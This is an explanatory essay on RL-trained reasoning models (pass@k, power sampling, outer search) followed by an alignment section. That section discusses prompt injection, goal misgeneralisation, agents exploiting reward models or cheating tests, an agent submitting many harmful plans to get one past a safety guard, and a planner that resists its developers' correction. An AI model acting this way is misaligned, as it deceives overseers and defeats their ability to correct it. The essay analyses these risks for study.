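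In January 2025, Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi k1.5 model had reached similar results without tree search, value functions or process reward models. But DeepSeek returned to learned judges later that year. Its DeepSeekMath-V2 system generates many proofs, has a model grade them, and refines the best ones over several rounds. With this extra computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The grader assesses whole proofs, so DeepSeek could use outer search without valuing every intermediate step.

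### New ability or more reliable old ability?

If a model learns only from its own successful attempts, training may simply make it repeat things it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem from n attempts, of which c were correct, they calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

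and then average over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 indicates which problems lie within the model's reach at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, this is how a 7-billion-weight Qwen model changed as it trained on problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

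| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In another comparison, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the untrained model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes correct solutions easier to find but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. However, the distilled model they tested stayed ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

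They attribute this to the number of possible outputs in language, which is far too large for random exploration. AlphaZero could start from random moves because every finished game has a result, but random text almost never solves a mathematical problem. Training therefore has to start from a pretrained model, whose existing tendencies limit which solutions it tries.

The table supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Most of the improvement in pass@1 came by step 150, when pass@256 had fallen by less than a point on Omni-MATH and risen by a point on MATH500. Three of the six training algorithms ended slightly above the untrained model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. The larger drops in pass@256 came with longer training.

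Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, build their reply on this kind of pattern. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which is almost zero for large k unless p is tiny. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already practically certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model rely on fewer kinds of solution and so lose others. In their own run, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

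Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. R1-Zero learns nothing from a group of failures, but Chen and colleagues give wrong answers a score of −1, so even a group of failures can make those answers less likely and others more likely.

During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable, though more went from solvable to unsolvable. The gains are weaker evidence of new ability than they sound, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the "unsolvable" problems were therefore probably just very hard. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the losses mainly on such borderline problems, where training can settle on a wrong approach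 before it has seen a rare correct one.

Lucky guesses also complicate the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck. They also read some of the base model's rare solutions and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked.

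The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it could not have solved before in any practical number of attempts.

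### How much a few words can change

If training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, better sampling from the untrained model might achieve the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing solutions with probability proportional to

$$p(\text{solution})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

With α = 4, solutions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would instead have probabilities of about 87%, 11% and 2%. This *power sampling* needs more computation per answer but no verifier or training. Karan and Du report accuracy similar to that of reinforcement learning, and *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times as fast.

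Later tests of power sampling were less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that it improved results by 2 to 4 percentage points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that power sampling beat making the model's word choices less random only when the base model already suited the task. The paper also describes training a model to imitate the power distribution directly, which moves this run-time work into the weights too.

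Zhang and colleagues then looked for the decisions that did matter. They ran an untrained 4-billion-weight model alongside its trained version. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, and the untrained model's everywhere else.

| Method on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
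| Untrained model with about 4% of tokens from the trained one | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Four per cent of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. They also changed what came after them, since the mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the untrained model's. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't have the same benefit, so the trained model had learned something about when to reconsider. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which suggests that training had removed some of the untrained model's useful variety.

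*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the inside of the network and reaches a compatible conclusion, that training changes what a model outputs more than how it represents errors in arithmetic. Together, these results suggest that much of the improvement comes from better control over skills the model already had. But the models were fairly small (none of those named here has more than 32 billion weights), and most of the problems were mathematical. A frontier laboratory that trains for longer on more varied tasks might get different results.

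### Where outer search survives

Even a well-trained reasoning model benefits from more than one attempt. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single attempt, 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer, and 90.0% when it counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. Taking the most common answer requires no verifier, so companies can sell a product that provides most of the benefit. In 2025, Google described the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models as generating many ideas in parallel, then revising or combining them. OpenAI and xAI also offered versions of their models that reason in parallel.

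The balance between search and learned policies has shifted in mathematical proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof needed a formal proof checker, a tree search and days of extra training on individual problems. A year later, an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5 hours. It still explored solutions in parallel, but did not need a formal checker or problems translated by hand into a formal language. Proof checkers remain valuable when people need certainty, because a convincing written proof can still be wrong.

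For open-ended research, the outer system may organise several lines of work at once. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system for mathematicians that runs workstreams in parallel and has reviewers look for faults in the results. Fixed rules in the program help stop the system from taking an easy way out when a problem is intractable, and the mathematician can redirect the research while it is under way. This search is much looser than AlphaProof's because it doesn't use a single score to decide which line of work is best.

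Outsiders often can't tell how much of a result comes from search. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published less detail about their leading models than DeepSeek has. They don't generally say how many attempts a parallel mode makes, how it selects among them, or whether tree search produced some of the training data. A model that appears to answer directly may have learned from a great deal of search, or may have generated many replies and shown only one.

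The program around a model, called a *harness*, can also affect results even when it does no searching. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions, and determines how much of a long history the model can see. In puzzle games such as ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules, a model needs to know what its earlier actions did. A low score can therefore reflect poor access to information rather than poor planning, so a fair comparison of two systems uses the same harness and the same objective for both.

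### What decides the balance

Putting work into the weights takes less total compute than run-time search when many people will use the result. R1-Zero's training generated about 5.3 million solutions. If training saved ten attempts on each later question, it would save as many solutions as it generated after about 530,000 questions. The equivalent figure for the chess labels is half a billion moves. This estimate leaves out the compute used to update the weights and write longer answers, but both would have to be very large to change the conclusion for a popular model.

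The number of possible sentences also favours learned policies, because a search can try only a tiny fraction of them and needs a policy to propose the few worth examining. Outer search is more useful when a verifier still works at run time, when errors have serious consequences, or when one difficult problem is worth days of computation. It then adds to the learned policy instead of replacing it.

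Novel tasks can be difficult for both methods. Training on familiar problems may not make a model likely to find the right approach to a new one, and outer search still depends on what the model generates.

Giving a model a new goal is a separate difficulty. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic, R1-Zero did well on reasoning tests but became worse at following other instructions. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as writing a summary in fewer than four sentences, it scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for its base model. The final R1 scored 83.3%, but only after DeepSeek had trained it on more general examples and on rewards from models of human preference. DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because with more steps the model tended to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

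## What follows for keeping AI systems aligned?

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. It can end up with the wrong objective because developers rewarded the wrong thing, because the network learned something other than what they rewarded, or because somebody changed the objective later. How much harm a wrong objective does, and how hard it is to correct, depend partly on whether the system can use the same abilities to pursue a different objective.

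### The argument in steps

When a planner keeps its objective in a separate component, an error in the objective doesn't make its predictions or search any worse, so it pursues the wrong goal skilfully. But its developers can correct the error by replacing only the objective.

If a network learned its goal and its skills together, an error in the goal may also damage the skills, leaving the system clumsy rather than dangerous. But the developers may have to train it again.

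A simple sum shows what the comparison depends on. If a system with a wrong goal does harm h per day, and people need d days to notice and c days to correct it, the total harm is

$$h\,(d + c)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner does 100 units of harm a day and takes one day to correct, while the network does 10 units a day and takes 90 days. If people need 30 days to notice the problem, the planner does 3,100 units of harm and the network 1,200. If they notice within a day, the figures are 200 and 910. The planner is safer only if people notice within about nine days. These figures assume that the system keeps running during the repair and that no single day does permanent damage. A slow repair matters less if developers can switch the system off at once.

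### Testing the steps

Whether an error in the goal damages an amortised network's skills depends on when the error occurs. The chess transformer played badly when it had to play Horde, which has a goal it wasn't trained on. But if developers make the mistake before training, the network becomes good at the wrong thing. If DeepMind's labels had rated losing moves highest, its transformer would presumably have become skilled at losing.

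A network can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies on their way to the far right, often ignoring the coin. The cheese-seeking network made a similar mistake when it headed for the top-right corner of the maze. These agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, and they had no separate objective that anyone could replace.

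Correcting a planner may not be easy either. Old stored values can misdirect its search, as they did in the corridor, and a model like MuZero's may lack information needed for the new objective. Developers have to update every component shaped by the old objective and write a better objective, which is often harder.

Retraining a network, however, can take little compute if the network already has the right skills. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used in pretraining. So real systems fit neither extreme well, and the effort needed to correct one depends as much on what it has already learned as on whether it searches.

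### Who is changing the objective?

Making a system easier to retarget has different consequences depending on where the change comes from.

| Source of the change | Examples | Effect of cheaper retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | a new reward function, or retraining on new preferences | mistakes take less time to correct |
| Users | a new prompt, goal image or verifier | the system has more uses, including harmful ones |
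| Accident | flawed training examples, or a misread instruction | small errors can redirect the whole system |

The same property can help with all three. Ten examples were enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects. A developer could have pushed those models in a better direction just as easily.

Developers can keep the three sources apart more easily if the objective has its own channel. A planner's reward function can be stored in a file that only they may edit, and nothing the planner observes will change it. A language model instead receives its instructions and observations as text in the same input. If an agent reads a web page containing the sentence "send the user's files to this address", it may treat the sentence as an instruction, a problem called *prompt injection*. Training can teach a model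 to give the user's request priority over a web page, but this learned behavior can fail in unusual cases.

### Staying close to the training data

Millidge's post for Conjecture argues that amortised systems are probably safer than planners. A planner with more computation can search further and may find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortised system's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network generalises, so he expects it to stay close to the behaviour in its training data. If unsafe behaviour is very improbable in that data, a better network will match that low probability more closely, so more computation should make the system safer. The main danger would then be misgeneralisation.

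His example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. A perfect predictor of today's text would write what people today imagine such a book might contain. This keeps the model predictable, but it also means the model can't provide the solution.

Millidge also thinks developers have more ways to influence an amortised system than an unlimited planner, whose behaviour depends entirely on its reward function. They can choose the amortised system's training data as well, and they might be able to give it a rough sense of human values without defining those values exactly.

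The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. It fits a planner whose world model, search and reward function are interchangeable parts. But Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) argues that such a planner has to learn things that don't matter for its present goal, in case a later goal needs them, and can't use shortcuts that suit only one goal. Millidge therefore treats complete freedom of goals as one end of a trade-off with efficiency, and expects most practical systems to be far from that end. He thinks a few general systems or many specialised ones will dominate, depending on how steep the trade-off is.

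The forum post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* notes that rewarding a Minecraft agent only for beating the game fails in practice, while rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources makes it much more likely to win. Some goals are therefore harder to instil than others. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent most likely to win is one trained to pursue a goal other than winning.

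Even if flexible systems are expensive, developers will probably build them when one system can serve millions of users, as they have with language models. The expense also doesn't protect against a bad goal that needs the same skills as the intended one. For example, a model that has learned to write working software needs little extra knowledge to aim at passing the tests by trickery.

Critics of Millidge's safety argument have focused on the claim that amortised systems don't search. One commenter on the Conjecture post argued that there are so many possible feed-forward networks, which process an input in a fixed number of steps, that some may well contain a direct optimiser. There is now some evidence of limited look-ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network without its outer search and could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with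 92% accuracy, in positions selected for the study. This look-ahead serves one fixed goal and is far from a general search that could take up any other goal.

Millidge acknowledged in 2022 that a search could form across many passes if a network reads its own earlier output, as with "scratch-pads". Reasoning models are now designed to work this way, so his caveat applies to the leading systems. Developers can also build planners around a language model. One commenter worried most about a program that has the model propose a few abstract steps, scores their predicted outcomes and then plans each step in more detail.

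Another commenter objected that modelling a distribution doesn't make a system benign, because any behaviour can be described as a distribution. Whether the system is benign depends on which behaviour the data contains. This matters more now that models learn from their own attempts, because training also reinforces any trick that gets past the verifier. Staying close to the training data is then reassuring only to the extent that the verifier that selected it is reliable.

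### Explicit objectives and guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, prefers to keep the objective separate from the network's learned behavior. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that choose actions by predicting their results. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning".

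His plan is to have the system search for actions that achieve a task without breaking fixed rules, or *guardrails*. One way to write this is

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{task}}(s_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(s_t)\le 0 \ \text{ for every guardrail } j$$

where the a's are actions, the world model predicts the states s, C measures how far each state falls short of the task, and G is positive when a state breaks a guardrail. Users could change C for each job while G stayed the same. In principle, this separates the part of the objective that users may retarget from the part they may not.

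LeCun's 2022 design is a hybrid of learned policy and run-time search. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a *configurator* that prepares the world model, the cost and the component that chooses actions for each task. Slides by LeCun (2022) also include a mode in which a policy reacts without planning. The design has a fixed *intrinsic cost*, which acts as its basic drives, and a trainable *critic* that predicts future costs. As a learned value function, the critic could carry old values into a new task unless the configurator or further training adjusts it.

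This approach has an advantage over Wentworth's proposal because nobody has to find the goal inside a trained network. The forum post *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* notes that such an agent may be inner aligned if somebody works out how to specify the cost. But alignment then depends almost entirely on that specification.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes responds to LeCun's suggestion of drives such as hunger, curiosity and pleasure at human joy. He argues that a robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from withholding electricity. To give it a drive for kindness, developers might ask people to rate video frames for signs of joy or pain, and train a network to predict the ratings. The robot could then discover that films with certain strange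 textures get higher scores from the network than any real scene, and want to watch them endlessly.

Byrnes identifies two places where generalisation could fail. The rating network has to score scenes unlike those people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the robot has tried. Planning makes both problems worse because it searches for the highest-scoring plan, which may score well only because of an error. Guardrails can also fail, because they apply to predicted states and can't block a harm that the world model doesn't predict.

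LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the system could not drift towards bad behaviour. Immutability protects the cost from users and accidents, but any mistake in it also stays until developers build a new version. Byrnes thinks the problem needs a solution before anyone builds a powerful system of this kind, though he doesn't claim that it is insoluble.

LeCun is much less worried, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run them. Leaks may explain how the agents got out, but not why they did something unwanted once they could.

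### Plans that fool the evaluator

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to any design in which an agent searches for the plan that an evaluator rates most highly. If developers want diamonds, and the evaluator predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent's real target is a high prediction. A plan that makes the evaluator predict too many diamonds reaches that target as well as a plan that produces them, and may do so more easily.

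The danger grows with the amount of search. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives its highest score to one plan in a million. An agent that considers ten random plans has a 0.001% chance of encountering one of these, while an agent that considers ten million is almost certain to. Gao and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiments, where stronger selection by a reward model eventually made answers worse.

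In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner instead proposes an agent whose values guide its search rather than serve as its target. An agent that values learning would use that value to decide which plans to think about next. If it foresaw that a plan would only trick it into believing it had learned something, it would have a reason to avoid that plan, because it would learn less. Its values would not need to withstand every possible plan, since it would not go looking for plans that trick it.

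Critics reply that developers still have to teach the agent the right values, and that slightly wrong values would guide its search towards slightly wrong ends. An agent that considers only a few plans is less likely to come across a deceptive one, but it may also be less capable. It can also fail to foresee the deception. Turner's distinction fits reasoning models better than classical planners, because no fixed program makes a reasoning model score every option against an objective. But METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that learned habits can lead to cheating too.

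### Prediction without an agent

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed separating an AI's knowledge from agency. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without having goals of its own. It could help with research, and it could check the actions of other AI systems and block those too likely to cause harm.

The system would weigh several theories instead of trusting the most likely one. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Under the third, an action has a 60% chance of causing harm, and under the other two it has none. The overall probability of harm is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. A guard with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though it is safe under the two most likely theories.

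Bengio would keep the most reusable competence and remove the objective, but someone else can add one back. DINO-WM's world model learned without rewards, and adding a goal image and a search procedure was enough to make it a planner. A user could likewise ask a predictor which action is most likely to achieve some aim, then take that action. The proposal therefore needs both a safe way to train the predictor and limits on who can use it and how.

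The guard also has to withstand an agent that searches for plans the guard will approve. If the guard approves one harmful plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a thousand different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns from rejections might succeed more often. Blocking an agent after its first few rejected plans would help more than checking each plan separately.

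### Does flexibility lead to power-seeking?

A different argument starts from how many goals would make an agent want to keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The agent picks the ending with the highest utility, and the utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways.

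| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

The agent stays alive under four utility assignments and dies under two. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns each assignment that favours death into one that favours the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple turns it into one that favours the apple. These swaps all produce different assignments, so at least twice as many assignments favour staying alive as favour death.

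The theorem generalises this count. Let θ be a parameter of the decision procedure, such as a utility function, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in the set B. Rearranging the numbers in θ gives a collection of variants called its *orbit*. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if every variant that favours A can be rearranged in n ways into permitted variants that favour B, with no overlap between the results. Then, within each orbit,

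$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{\theta' : p(A\mid\theta') > p(B\mid\theta')\}$$

In the example, A contains death, B contains the two fruits, and n is 2.

"Retargetable" here means that changing a parameter changes which outcomes the agent chooses. The earlier comparisons used the word for how much data, compute or editing it takes to change the goal, which this definition doesn't measure. An agent that always chooses death doesn't meet the definition. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three endings at random does, because it always has a two-thirds chance of staying alive, even though nobody could give it a goal.

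The parameter can also be the reward used in training. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. AlphaZero's training could produce players for nine new sets of rules, although it started from scratch each time. A fully amortised policy can therefore come from a highly retargetable process, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer amortised systems to planners.

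Turner and Tadepalli apply the argument to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent must explore many rooms. An early method, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could make it go elsewhere. Suppose a better method can train agents to reach a key in the first room or a sword further on. If it produces an agent that stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it produce one that leaves. The better method is more retargetable because it can find more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that capable training methods will, for most rewards, eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

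The theorem counts possible parameters, but developers don't choose parameters at random. Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and says that anyone who thinks good objectives are hard to choose must argue for that separately. Goal misgeneralisation provides part of that argument, since the CoinRun agents learned a goal their developers hadn't chosen. But it doesn't show that the accidental goals of powerful systems will usually favour taking power.

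Thorstad also objects to the inference that an agent that keeps its options open would disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent may have several goals that restrain one another. He notes that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, though he accepts that understanding a judgement doesn't guarantee acting on it.

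Turner (2022) argued that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and that an agent whose goals conflict with people's would very probably resist correction. Suppose a planner expects to score 100 by its present objective if it keeps that objective, and 0 if its developers replace it. If preventing the change lowers that score by 5, the planner expects 95 from resisting and 0 from cooperating, however easily the developers could edit the file that holds the objective.

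The calculation applies only to an agent that foresees the correction, can prevent it and gives no weight to its developers' wishes. A chess network that only outputs moves can neither foresee a correction nor prevent it. A language-model agent that writes out long plans and can run code may be able to do both. If so, whether it would resist depends on what its training has taught it to value.
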